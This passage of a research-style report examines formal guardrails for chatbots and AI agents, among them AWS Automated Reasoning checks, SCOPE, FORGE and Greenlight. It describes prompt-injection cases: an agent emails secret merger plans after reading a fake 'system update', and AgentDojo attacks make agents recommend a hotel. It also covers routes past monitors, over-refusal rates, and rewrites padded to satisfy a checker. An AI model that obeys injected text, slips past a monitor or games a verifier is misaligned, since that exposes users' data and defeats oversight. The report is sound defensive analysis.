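They ran programs from one search on cheap models with reasoning turned off, and gave two frontier reasoning models the undivided tasks.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE program | Qwen3-235B, SCOPE program | GPT-5.5, undivided task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undivided task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 78% | 90% | 94% | 96% |
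| Escalation | 91% | 78% | 89% | 78% |
| Plan | 86% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Tile-match | 89% | 86% | 82% | 83% |

(The Tile-match figures measure the overlap between the chosen tiles and the correct ones.)

On average, the cheap models came within about four points of GPT-5.5. Mazza and Levi estimate that a SCOPE program costs 9 to 47 times less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test sets have only 71 to 286 items each, and the frontier models didn't benefit from a search over labelled examples.

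Mazza and Levi used two existing tools to improve a single prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The better of the two results matched SCOPE on Coaching and Tile-match but scored nine points lower on Escalation and four points lower on Plan.

### How many questions to ask

Chatterji and colleagues wrote four versions of PL-Guard's policy, with help from GPT-5.5, and ran each on XSTest.

| Predicates | Unsafe compliance | Over-refusal | Seconds per prompt |
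|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 16.4% | 25.9 |
| 8 | 1.5% | 16.0% | 25.7 |
| 16 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |
| 24 | 0.5% | 14.4% | 32.5 |

Going from 4 to 16 predicates prevented three harmful responses and five needless refusals, too few to support a strong conclusion. Adding another eight predicates changed neither rate. Chatterji and colleagues wrote these policies with XSTest in mind, including a rule for figurative language, so a new policy might need a different number of predicates.

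The right number of predicates depends on the model that answers them. SCOPE's search produced more predicates for weaker models, because it splits any question that the model can't answer reliably. One run on the Coaching task with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three models used in the search, ended with a single question.

*SafePyramid* provides separate evidence from tests in which a model lists the policy rules that a conversation breaks. The score measures how closely that list matches the correct one. When GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open guardrail model from OpenAI, judged one rule at a time instead of the whole policy, its score rose from 23.6% to 52.4%. The much stronger GPT-5.5 improved only from 54.2% to 55.5%.

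GPT-5.5's average combines two opposite changes. Asking about one rule at a time lowered its score from 70.7% to 64.5% on rules that work independently, but raised it from 56.8% to 69.9% on policies with exceptions and extra conditions. However, in the one-at-a-time test, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule. A company would have to do that itself, and it is easy to miss an exception, as with Ryanair's refund policy.

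Narrow questions don't prevent careless reading either. When models judged whole policies, a common error was reacting to a keyword and missing its context. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that the chatbot had endorsed a claim when the chatbot had quoted or denied it. Models also applied exceptions because one phrase looked relevant, although the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't hold. They can make the same mistakes when judging a single predicate, such as "the response gives harmful instructions".

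### Stability across runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same text, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Malik and colleagues ran every contract decision ten times at that setting and counted how often each method was right in all ten runs. PolicyGuard's accuracy was 93.4% in a single run and 92.1% when all ten runs had to be right, a drop of 1.3 points. The accuracy of the four prompts dropped by 6.8 to 8.9 points.

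The rules and formulas never change between runs, so only the answers to the questions can vary. A changed answer often doesn't change the result. In the NDA rule, for example, if the contract waives marking altogether, the system flags it regardless of the other four answers.

Stable verdicts can still be wrong. PolicyGuard gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 97.0% of decisions, but was right in all ten for only 92.1%. The other 4.9%, about 23 decisions, were wrong every time, so repeating the runs would not have revealed the errors. Agreement between ARc's translations can also hide an error if the translators share a misreading.

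Mazza and Levi found a larger difference on Tile-match. Over five runs, the two cheap models with a SCOPE program changed their prediction at least once on 5–7% of items, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 26% and GPT-5.5 on 37%. They measured this on only one of the four tasks, which they chose because each item requires several decisions, any of which can change.

The comparison also changes both whether the task is divided and whether the model reasons first. The cheap models answered without reasoning, while the frontier models reasoned at length before answering, which gives their output more room to vary. Separating the two effects would require running the cheap models on the undivided task as well, and Mazza and Levi report no stability figures for that.

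### A strong model's reading in place of a proof

When ARc returns a Valid verdict, it also returns a proof that covers every situation the formulas allow. A SCOPE program has no such proof and has only been shown to pass a finite set of examples. Mazza and Levi state that the program's correctness depends on a strong model's reading of the policy, and that verifying such programs is an open problem.

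The strong model that labels the new examples, Opus 4.8, also writes them. An example enters the training set only if its label matches the one Opus 4.8 intended when writing it, which filters out some mistakes. But a misreading that the model makes consistently would pass the filter.

Two published examples show what the search can find. In Coaching, the critic had rejected a message for containing more than one sentence. The message did have two, but the critic cited "three separate statements joined by semicolons" as evidence, which was false. The policy counts a correct rejection with false evidence as an error by the critic, but the Python code accepted the rejection because it checked only that the message had too many sentences.

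The other example is a vague phrase in Escalation, where a message doesn't count as a repetition if it adds "new information that changes the situation". A customer asks for a refund on a blender that never arrived, then learns from the tracking page that somebody signed for it, and asks again. Opus 4.8 counted this as a change in the situation, from a lost parcel to a disputed delivery. The program's question had narrowed the phrase to information that changes what the user "fundamentally needs", so the small model counted the message as a repetition. A support manager could reasonably agree with the small model, since the customer wanted a refund both times. The search treats Opus 4.8's reading as correct and revises the program to match.

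People set some limits on this by labelling examples. The search starts with those examples and returns the program that scores highest on them. Coaching had 103 examples, but Tile-match had only 39. If no example involves a particular clause, the program's handling of that clause depends entirely on how Opus 4.8 read it.

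## What happens to answers that are not approved?

ARc itself doesn't block anything. AWS designed it to return findings only, so the company's own software decides whether to send an answer, change it or hold it back. At the rates measured on ConditionalQA-logic, with three translations that must agree, 1,000 answers would divide like this:

| | Answer is valid | Answer is not valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
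| Approved | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Not approved | 570 | 324 | 894 |

The simplest option is to block every unapproved answer and show a standard message, but this would withhold 570 correct answers along with the 324 bad ones. Showing the answers with a warning keeps the correct ones, but the warning would be almost no evidence that anything is wrong, because 64% of the unapproved answers are valid, compared with 67% of all answers. Customers would see the warning on nine answers out of ten and would probably learn to ignore it.

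Language models can ignore warnings. *EviACT* (2026) tested an agent that repairs software bugs. The agent fixed 81.0% of 300 bugs when a failed check stopped it from moving on, but 72.7% when it received the same results only as advice.

The remaining options are to pass the answer to staff, ask the customer a question, or have a language model rewrite the answer. AWS recommends different actions for different verdicts, based on the feedback that comes with each.

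| Verdict | Feedback from ARc | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The rules that the claim contradicts | Rewrite, and block if several attempts fail |
| Satisfiable | A scenario where the claim is true and one where it is false | Add the missing condition, or ask the customer |
| Impossible | The rules that conflict with the premises | Ask the customer to clarify, then suspect the policy model |
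| TranslationAmbiguous | Two differing translations, and a situation that fits only one of them | Ask the customer what they meant |
| NoTranslations | The text that ARc couldn't translate | Send the answer unchecked, or use another kind of guardrail |
| TooComplex | None | Split the text, or show a standard message |

The advice on NoTranslations assumes that the answer is off-topic. If the policy model instead lacks a variable for something the policy covers, the customer gets an unchecked answer about the policy. Answers can also go unchecked by accident, because with two of the three ways of calling the service, ARc skips any request in which the developer hasn't marked the text to be checked, and the request succeeds without an error. AWS tells developers to confirm that a usage counter in the response is above zero.

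### Rewriting with the solver's feedback

*Automated Reasoning checks rewriting chatbot reference implementation*, by Buliani, describes a sample AWS chatbot that automates the rewriting. The chatbot takes the worst finding first and gives the language model the answer and ARc's feedback. If the finding is Satisfiable or TranslationAmbiguous, the model chooses whether to rewrite the answer or ask the customer up to five questions. ARc checks each new version until the answer is Valid or the chatbot reaches a limit, which AWS suggests setting at two to five rounds.

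Take the answer "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund." ARc returns Satisfiable with two scenarios like these:

- **Claim true:** *days* = 12, *receipt* is true, *refund* is true.
- **Claim false:** *days* = 12, *receipt* is false, *agrees* is false, *refund* is false.

Given that the receipt makes a difference, the model rewrites the answer as "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund if you have the receipt." Having the receipt is now a premise, rule 1 of the shop's policy requires the refund, and the verdict is Valid. Alternatively, the chatbot could ask whether the customer has the receipt. The customer then has to answer an extra question, but the chatbot can give a plain yes or no afterwards.

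When the loop reaches its limit, AWS allows the chatbot to show the best version so far with a warning. *PolicyMem* (2026) describes a guardrail that uses a similar loop but shows a refusal in place of any answer that still fails. For a lender, the refusal is safer.

More detailed feedback can improve the model's answers. In VERGE, Singh and colleagues give the model a minimal set of claims to change to remove the contradiction. With this feedback, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 74.5% on six sets of reasoning problems. The average was 67.1% when the feedback listed the conflicting statements without proposing a fix, and 63.0% when it indicated only that the answer had failed. ARc's feedback for an Invalid answer, a list of contradicted rules, most resembles the feedback that listed conflicting statements without a fix.

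A model's criticism of its own work does not replace a solver. In the same experiments, repeated self-criticism without a solver made results worse over the rounds in 85.2% of trials.

### How often ARc approves the rewrite

An and colleagues collected customer-facing policies from six businesses, had people vet the policy models, and let a language model revise the answers that ARc had not approved. The share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% over three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the two scenarios show fairly directly what is missing.

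| Starting verdict | Approved within five rounds | Average rounds needed, if approved |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% | 2.40 |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% | 1.45 |
| NoTranslations | 40.0% | 2.33 |
| TranslationAmbiguous | 24.6% | 1.71 |
| Impossible | 0.0% | – |

An and colleagues don't report the counts behind these rates. Some groups may be tiny, since 83.3% could be five out of six and 40.0% could be two out of five.

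The zero for Impossible makes sense if the customer's question contradicts the rules. The passenger whom Ryanair refused to let on board really did not travel, and rewording the chatbot's answer cannot change that, so someone has to correct the rules. An and colleagues also found that revising the policy model worked better than revising the answer in the TranslationAmbiguous and NoTranslations cases, where the usual causes were overlapping or missing variables. Buliani's sample chatbot nevertheless sends Impossible answers back to the language model for rewriting, which, based on these figures, wastes a few rounds.

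The approval rate rose much more slowly on ConditionalQA-logic, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote the answers. ARc approved 10.5% of the answers at the start, 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% (123 of 522) after ten. Vetting may explain part of the gap between the two experiments, but the policies and questions also differed.

A current model would probably make better use of the feedback than Sonnet 3.7, which dates from early 2025. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tested how well recent models write proofs about programs and revise them using a checker's error reports. With revision, the share of correct proofs rose from 56.4% to 79.7% overall, and from 54.5% to 97.5% for the Claude Opus model. However, those models worked directly on the formal text that the checker reads, whereas a chatbot's rewritten answer has to be translated into formal logic again.

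### Correct, or only acceptable to the checker?

In both of ARc's revision experiments, an answer counts as a success when ARc approves it. Nobody labelled the revised answers by hand. As a substitute, An and colleagues had other checkers judge the final answers on ConditionalQA-logic. They also ran the same ten-round loop with feedback from those checkers. The table shows each method's approvals of its own rewrites, followed by two columns giving the share of those approvals that an outside judge rejected (calculated from the published soundness figures).

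| Source of feedback | Approved at the start | Approved after ten rounds | Of these, rejected by three LLM judges | Of these, rejected by FACTS Grounding, by span | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 23.6% | 43% | 26% | 1 |
| Three LLM judges | 23.8% | 77.6% | – | 11% | 9 |
| One LLM judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 44% | 19% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, by span | 38.7% | 100.0% | 46% | – | 14 |
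| FACTS Grounding, JSON | 53.6% | 99.6% | 54% | 22% | 14 |

ARc's final answers have the highest soundness under every outside judge, as An and colleagues conclude, but their measure gives an advantage to methods that approve few answers. The answers ARc approved were not clearly sounder than those other methods approved. The three judges rejected 43% of ARc's approved rewrites, about the same share as for rewrites approved by the single judge, and FACTS Grounding rejected a larger share of ARc's approvals than of any other method's.

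These rejected answers may still have been correct, since both kinds of judge also failed to approve many valid answers in the main comparison. But the cross-check gives no reason to think that an approved rewrite is more reliable when the feedback came from a solver.

ARc looks much better in the last column, which covers the 14 questions that the documents don't answer. It approved a reply to only one of them, while the other methods approved between 9 and 14. This is again partly because ARc approves few replies in general. At its overall rate of 23.6%, it would have approved about three, and with so few questions the difference between one and three could easily be chance. Some of the replies may also have become harmless, because a model could have revised its answer to "the document doesn't cover this", which would be correct but would still count as an error here.

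#### Evidence from tests with known answers

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering the question because it uses problems with known answers. The system, also from AWS, translates each step of a model's reasoning into logic, and a solver checks whether the step follows from the source text, common sense or earlier steps. If the reasoning fails the check, the model gets the errors and one chance to revise.

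| Test | Reasoning that passed the check | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic problems) | 45.2% → 60.6% | 75.8% → 73.7% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% → 36.9% | 81.4% → 80.5% |
| SARA (US tax law) | 15.2% → 23.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% |

Far more of the reasoning passed after the revision, but the models didn't get more answers right. Some of the reasoning may have improved even where the final answer stayed the same, which is valuable in itself. On ProofWriter, 94% of the answers whose reasoning passed at once were right, compared with about 80% of those whose reasoning passed only after revision. The gap was small on the other two tests.

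One reason to expect such a gap is that every round gives a bad answer another chance to slip through. If an answer stayed bad through five rewrites and each of the six checks independently had ARc's 1.8% chance of falsely approving it, the total chance would be

1 − 0.982⁶ ≈ 10%

The true figure could be lower, since some rewrites fix the mistake and a checker that catches an error once will often catch it again. It could also be higher, because the feedback steers the model towards wording the checker accepts. ARc's 99.4% soundness applies to a single check of one answer, not to repeated rewriting and checking.

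The rewriting prompt also risks making correct answers wrong. An and colleagues' version presents the feedback as an explanation of why the original answer is incorrect. Most of the answers that ARc doesn't approve on this test are correct, so the model is often told to fix an answer that was already right. An and colleagues don't report how many correct answers became wrong this way. AWS's published template is more careful because it gives the verdict and allows the model to reply that it needs more information.

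#### Answers with too many conditions

A rewrite can also be true but unhelpful to the customer. Instead of adding the receipt, the model might have written, "You bought the kettle 12 days ago, so you get a refund if the manager agrees." ARc would approve this, because the manager's agreement guarantees a refund on day 12 with or without a receipt. But a customer who has the receipt would then seek the manager's permission unnecessarily.

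ARc would also approve "if you have the receipt and the manager agrees". Adding premises never makes a valid conclusion invalid, so the rewriting model can add conditions and keep a Valid verdict, as long as they don't contradict each other or the rules. In the extreme case, it could use the conclusion as a premise and write, "You get a refund if you're entitled to one."

Software could catch some of this padding by removing one condition at a time and using a solver to test whether the conclusion still follows. In the version with both conditions, the test would show that the manager's agreement is unnecessary. It wouldn't catch "if the manager agrees" when that is the only condition, because the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

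Automatic programming has the same problem. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) had a language model write programs along with formal specifications, and a verifier check the programs against the specifications. Of the programs that passed on one set of tasks, 9.5% were "shell-only", meaning that their specifications had lost the clauses describing what the program should do. Without the system's library of guidance on verification, the share was 37.8%. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) treats acceptance by the verifier as the weakest of three tests for such programs. The next weakest requires the proof to refer to something defined in the specification. The equivalent for a guardrail is to check whether the list of supporting rules is empty, which would catch the answer about a refund for customers who are "entitled to one".

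### The work left for people

Answers that the loop can't resolve go to staff, unless the company blocks them. The next table is based on an assumed two minutes of staff time per answer.

| For every 1,000 answers | Approved | Left for staff | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail, staff check everything | – | 1,000 | 33 |
| ConditionalQA-logic, one check | 106 | 894 | 30 |
| ConditionalQA-logic, ten rounds of rewriting | 236 | 764 | 25 |
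| Six businesses, one check | 90 | 910 | 30 |
| Six businesses, three rounds of rewriting | 460 | 540 | 18 |

ARc would save about three of the 33 hours without rewriting, and 15 with three rounds of rewriting on the vetted policies. However, nobody has counted how many of the resulting 460 approvals are wrong. Customers would also have to wait, because an answer that is rewritten three times needs four checks. At 5 to 15 seconds each, the checks add 20 to 60 seconds to the time it takes to write the new versions, and AWS charges for all four.

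The reviewers' task also changes with the quality of the chatbot. If 95% of its answers were valid and ARc's error rates stayed the same, staff would have to review about 857 of every 1,000 answers after a single check, and 49 of those, or roughly one in 17, would be bad. People who rarely find mistakes tend to read less carefully.

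## What does the logical proof not guarantee?

ARc can return Valid for a wrong answer, even if every formula is a faithful translation. The solver proves that a conclusion follows from the rules and the premises, but it can't check whether the premises are true.

### False premises

A customer writes, "I bought the kettle 12 days ago and I have the receipt," and the chatbot replies that they get a refund. The translation is accurate and the verdict is Valid, but the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago. The solver has proved that the shop owes a refund *if* the customer bought the kettle 12 days ago and has the receipt. That is still true, but this customer doesn't meet the condition.

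The damage is small if a clerk checks the receipt before paying. But if the answer counts as a binding promise or triggers the payment, the customer gets money by typing the wrong number. ARc returns the premises along with the verdict, so the company's software could compare *days* = 12 with the order database before sending the answer. For facts that no database records, such as whether the customer still has a paper receipt, the chatbot can keep the condition in its reply ("if you have the receipt, you get a refund") and let the clerk check it.

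The rules can also be out of date. AWS has customers save a fixed version of the policy model and attach it to the guardrail. If the shop then shortens its return period to 14 days and nobody updates the policy model, ARc will keep proving that a kettle bought 20 days ago qualifies for a refund.

### Text outside the policy

The proof doesn't cover claims that the policy model has no variable for, such as the promise to pay return postage. ARc also can't detect off-topic answers. AWS recommends running ARc alongside its other guardrails, such as topic policies and content filters, which block or pass text without proving anything about it.

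ARc also supports only US English. A company with Spanish-speaking customers would have to translate each answer into English first, and no solver checks that translation either.

### Text written to mislead the translator

The wording of a message cannot make a solver drop a rule, so an attacker would target the language models that produce the formulas, because they read whatever the customer types. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes the same weak point in a program that solves Sudoku puzzles from pictures. A neural network reads the digits and a solver fills in the grid. The finished grid always obeys the rules of Sudoku for the digits that the network read, so any errors come from misread digits.

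In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a model should only process, and the model follows them. ARc checks text exactly as it arrives, and AWS states that ARc has no protection against such attacks. AWS tells customers to add content filters to catch them, so the overall protection depends partly on how often those filters fail.

To get a wrong answer approved, the injected text would have to make the translators add a premise or weaken the conclusion. ARc should make that harder because its translators can use only the policy model's variables and can't change its rules, and by default all three translations must agree. But the translators all read the same text, so a passage that misleads one may well mislead the others.

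There is very little evidence on how well these guardrails work against a determined attacker. The bad answers in ConditionalQA-logic were not written to fool the translators, so ARc's false-positive rate of 1.8% is not an estimate of its rate on hostile text.

The closest experiments are on AI agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarize an outside company's document and email the summary. The document contained a fake "system update" that demanded top-secret merger plans for an external auditor. The agent's prompt forbade such leaks, but the agent sent the plans in all five trials. GPT-4.1-mini is a small, old model, and a translator that only writes formulas has far fewer ways to obey an attacker. Still, the experiment shows that a model can follow instructions in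 a text it was supposed to summarize.

An attacker may not need to exploit a translation error, because a customer who lies about the date of purchase can get a Valid verdict even when the translation is perfect.

### Rules that no guardrail can enforce perfectly

Some rules cannot be enforced perfectly by any guardrail, however good its translation. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, for a language model that can produce every finite text, some guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. A set of texts is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for any text and in finite time, whether it belongs to the set.

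One half of the proof is immediate: if an algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, that algorithm can serve as the guardrail.

For the other half, suppose an exact guardrail exists. Then an algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. The guardrail's verdict may depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so the algorithm first needs a prompt that can produce the text. It tries all combinations of prompts and the model's random choices in a fixed order until one produces the text. This search always ends because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then gives the prompt and the text to the guardrail, whose verdict is correct by assumption.

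If the set is undecidable, every guardrail makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guardrail made only finitely many, someone could correct them with a list of exceptions and get an exact guardrail, which can't exist.

#### Truth and effect

A rule against false statements is undecidable even for statements about whole numbers, addition and multiplication. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can list all the true ones and no false ones. An exact guardrail could produce that list by checking every statement and keeping the ones that pass.

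Rules about a program's effects, such as "Do not output a program that deletes customer records," fail for a similar reason. For any program X, one can write a second program that runs X with its output switched off and then deletes the records. The second program deletes the records only if X finishes. A guardrail that judged all such programs correctly would therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

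Amer and colleagues extend this result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for an idealized reader who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They stress that their theorem is not about persuading people.

#### Blocking too much

The theorem applies only to guardrails that must never pass a forbidden text and never block a permitted one. A guardrail can avoid the first error by blocking everything. A more useful one passes whatever it can prove acceptable and blocks the rest, as ARc is meant to do. If the policy is undecidable, such a guardrail must block infinitely many permitted texts, but these could all be texts that nobody ever writes.

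Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no minimum for the average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some guardrail passes nothing forbidden and blocks permitted texts as rarely as one likes. It could be a list of the permitted texts among the most common outputs, although somebody would have to work out which texts belong on it. If a chatbot's answers have a maximum length, the number of possible answers is finite, so an exact guardrail exists in principle as an enormous table. For an undecidable policy, no general method can produce that table from the length limit.

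The theorem doesn't explain why ARc approves so few correct answers, because the shop's refund rules need only comparisons such as *days* ≤ 30, which a solver can always decide. The difficulty is that the set of English answers that break the refund policy isn't defined until somebody decides what every sentence means.

What the theorem does rule out is a general promise of perfect enforcement. Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate, for a stated kind of use and a stated adversary. The adversary matters because a low average error can hide a large loss:

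expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ is the attacker's chance of getting a forbidden output past the guardrail, and λ is the smallest loss such an output causes. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, and each success costs the company at least $2,000, the company loses at least $1 per conversation on average, however well the guardrail handles everyone else.

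Blocking more output is not always safer, because a guardrail that withholds every unproved statement might also withhold a safety warning such as "Stop using that kettle, the handle comes off."

### Checking actions instead of text

A monitor can easily stop a program just before it deletes customer records, even though it may be impossible to tell from the program's text whether it will delete them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, without predicting what the program will do, as long as it can inspect every action before it runs and stop each one.

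AI agents act through tool calls, which a monitor can check in this way. Suppose the shop's agent pays refunds with a call such as `issue_refund(order="K1047", amount=39)`. The check can use the order number to look up the purchase date in the shop's database, so it gets *days* from a record instead of from the customer's message. No language model has to translate anything, and lying about the date doesn't help the customer. Injected text can still mislead the agent, but it doesn't reach the check. The check still needs a trustworthy source for the receipt, such as a scanned barcode.

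#### A rule in Datalog

Palumbo and colleagues built a monitor of this kind, called FORGE, for which people write the rules in Datalog, a logic language that originated in database research. The following rule would have stopped the email with the merger plans:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

It blocks an action *a* if the action sends something outside the organization, untrusted content has influenced it, and it carries secret information. The tool call alone doesn't reveal the last two facts, because an email to an outside address can be perfectly innocent. FORGE therefore records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Two further rules pass the "tainted" label along these links:

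`Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).`

`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).`

The first rule labels anything from an untrusted source as tainted, and the second does the same for any event *e* that depends on a tainted event *f*. The "secret" label spreads in the same way. In the merger case, the email depends on both the outside document and the secret file, so it inherits both labels and FORGE blocks it. FORGE cautiously treats everything in the agent's conversation history as an influence on its next step, so it can block an email that had nothing to do with the secret file.

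Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so it treats a missing approval as no approval. ARc would allow for both possibilities, as it does with the missing receipt. Datalog's approach is safer for permissions, provided the rules require an approval before they allow the action. Datalog also always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, while an SMT solver can time out. In one test with 32 agents running at once, FORGE's checks took a median of less than a millisecond, compared with 5 to 15 seconds for ARc.

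FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the recorded facts are accurate, and the policy expresses what its owner wants. For example, an agent that opened its own network connection outside the software FORGE monitors would escape the check.

#### What the monitor stopped

With FORGE, the merger plans stayed secret in all 15 trials, five for each of three sets of rules. A larger test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while attackers hide instructions in the material it reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool outputs.

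| Protection | Attacks that took effect | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Language model picks the permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, strict rules | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, rules on the source of each value | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted, which makes it useless for many ordinary tasks. The other set of FORGE rules checks where each value in a tool call came from. If the user named the recipient of a payment, for instance, the agent can still pay after reading a suspicious email. The agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under these rules as under the strict ones, and no more attacks got through. But exact enforcement of these rules still reduced the number of completed tasks by about a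 quarter compared with the reminder alone.

Enforcing the rules with FORGE slightly improved how often agents completed tasks in a customer-service test. Palumbo and colleagues wrote an airline's and a retailer's policies in Datalog, then ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without FORGE. The agents had the policy in their prompt in both cases. FORGE raised the share of completed tasks from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer. When it blocked a call, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent often found a permitted way to finish. Of the 68 airline conversations with a blocked call, 52 still ended successfully.

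#### The policy still needs translating

Checking tool calls removes most of the translation at run time, but somebody still has to turn the written policy into rules. Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model do this for the airline's policy, with several checks on the result:

- **Coverage:** The system splits the policy into numbered requirements, and every Datalog rule has to cite one. A program then looks for requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement.
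- **Back-translation:** A model that sees only the Datalog rule describes it in English, and the system compares the description with the original requirement.
- **Agreement with a judge:** The rules must give the same verdicts as an LLM judge on tool calls recorded during ten practice tasks.

The coverage check finds requirements that the translator skipped but not ones that the translator got wrong, because a requirement with a faulty rule still counts as covered.

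Palumbo and colleagues produced five translations in this way and tested each in 15 conversations on three new tasks. The handwritten policy and two of the translations succeeded in all 15, and the other three translations succeeded in 14, 13 and 10. Seven of the eight failures were in the same task, where the monitor blocked a cancellation that the airline allows.

The airline accepts a cancellation if the ticket is in business class, if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, or if the airline itself cancelled the flight. It also accepts one if the customer has travel insurance and is cancelling because of health or weather. The main fault in the translated rules was that they required a health or weather reason for every cancellation.

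Every translated policy had matched the judge's verdicts on all the recorded calls. The recordings behind the faulty rule contained only three attempts to cancel, and the judge had classified all three as violations, so a rule that forbade all cancellations would also have matched. The judge and the translator also used the same model, so a shared misreading would not have produced a disagreement.

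This fault prevented customers from getting cancellations they were entitled to. A rule that was too loose could pass the same checks if none of the recorded calls violated the requirement it was meant to enforce.

### AWS Greenlight

In December 2025, AWS announced a service that converts rules in ordinary language into Cedar, AWS's language for access rules, and checks every tool call against them (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025). The newer Greenlight adds more analysis of the rules before they take effect.

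Greenlight denies the agent every tool and network destination by default, and the company decides which ones to open. A language model drafts the rules, then a solver checks them for conflicts and, according to Pogorelec, for ways the agent could reach something outside its approved access. Before staff accept a change, they can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. The approved rules run outside the agent's software, so the agent can't edit them.

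The solver examines combinations of permissions as well as single rules. The analyst Frank Dickson told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that the solver searches every order in which an agent could call its tools for a sequence that breaks a rule (*AWS推出Greenlight*, 2026). Permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each be harmless, but an agent with both could email the records to an outsider.

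This analysis can establish that no sequence of calls breaks the rules as written but not, as Dickson points out, that the rules are right. Suppose a company's handbook caps automatic refunds at $500 and the drafting model writes $5,000. If no other rule mentions a cap, the solver will find no conflict. A reviewer has to notice the wrong amount, and the preview of blocked calls wouldn't help much because it leaves out the refunds between $500 and $5,000 that the rule wrongly allows.

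The proofs also depend on assumptions about the tools, which Dickson says AWS's documentation lists openly:

- The analysis assumes that tools report correctly what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake.
- Greenlight can't identify an administrator unless a rule or the tool call supplies that information.
- A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" would miss "ACME Limited".
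- The access check covers the gateway that the company names. It doesn't confirm that the agent has no other route.

The faulty identity check is the false premise again, this time from a piece of software instead of a customer.

Some rules can't be stated exactly. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, told CBINEWS that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman told consulting firms that customers "need your help" to put such tools into practice.

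Greenlight is too new to judge by results. The companies Pogorelec names, including Delta Air Lines and the mortgage technology firm LoanLogics, describe what they plan to do with it.

### What an agent writes

In AgentDojo, ten of 4,745 attacks succeeded against FORGE's less strict rules. All ten made the agent recommend a particular hotel in its final reply. Recommending a hotel takes no tool call, so the monitor had nothing to check.

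Running the reply itself through the monitor wouldn't restore exact enforcement. Amer and colleagues prove that if the forbidden act is delivering a certain kind of text, the monitor still has to decide whether the text is forbidden, which was the original difficulty. A tool call that sends an email has the same problem, because a rule can check the recipient, which is a structured field, but the body is prose.

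Even rules about tool calls can depend on what the customer wrote. The airline's policy forbids adding paid luggage unless the customer asked for it, and requires consent before a booking. The Datalog rules therefore rely on facts such as "the user requested bags", which software has to extract from the conversation. In the task with the blocked cancellations, the check for a valid reason didn't recognize the customer's wording. The handwritten policy couldn't recognize that wording either, but it succeeded because it didn't require a reason for every cancellation.

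Palumbo and colleagues tried a language model for this kind of reading in a personal assistant that shares information between its user's contacts. A manager asks whether Alex is free this week. The assistant's first draft mentions medical appointments, dinner with Alex's parents and stress over a failed pitch. One rule uses a language model to check whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's absence. The check returns yes, the monitor blocks the draft, and the next version gives only the times when Alex is busy or free.

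The logic around that question is exact, but the model can answer it wrongly, and one wrong "no" would reveal Alex's medical appointments to the manager. Palumbo and colleagues call the model's error rate on such questions under attack an open problem. They suggest that, much as PL-Guard does for chatbots, rules could carry the model's uncertainty forward instead of rounding it to yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) similarly combines probabilities with a Datalog record of the agent's actions.

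The same assistant also has a rule that blocks every reply to an outside client about an unreleased product until a vice-president has approved the sharing. The rule checks only for a record of that approval and doesn't read the reply, so no wording can get around it. But once the approval exists, the rule places no limit on what the reply contains.
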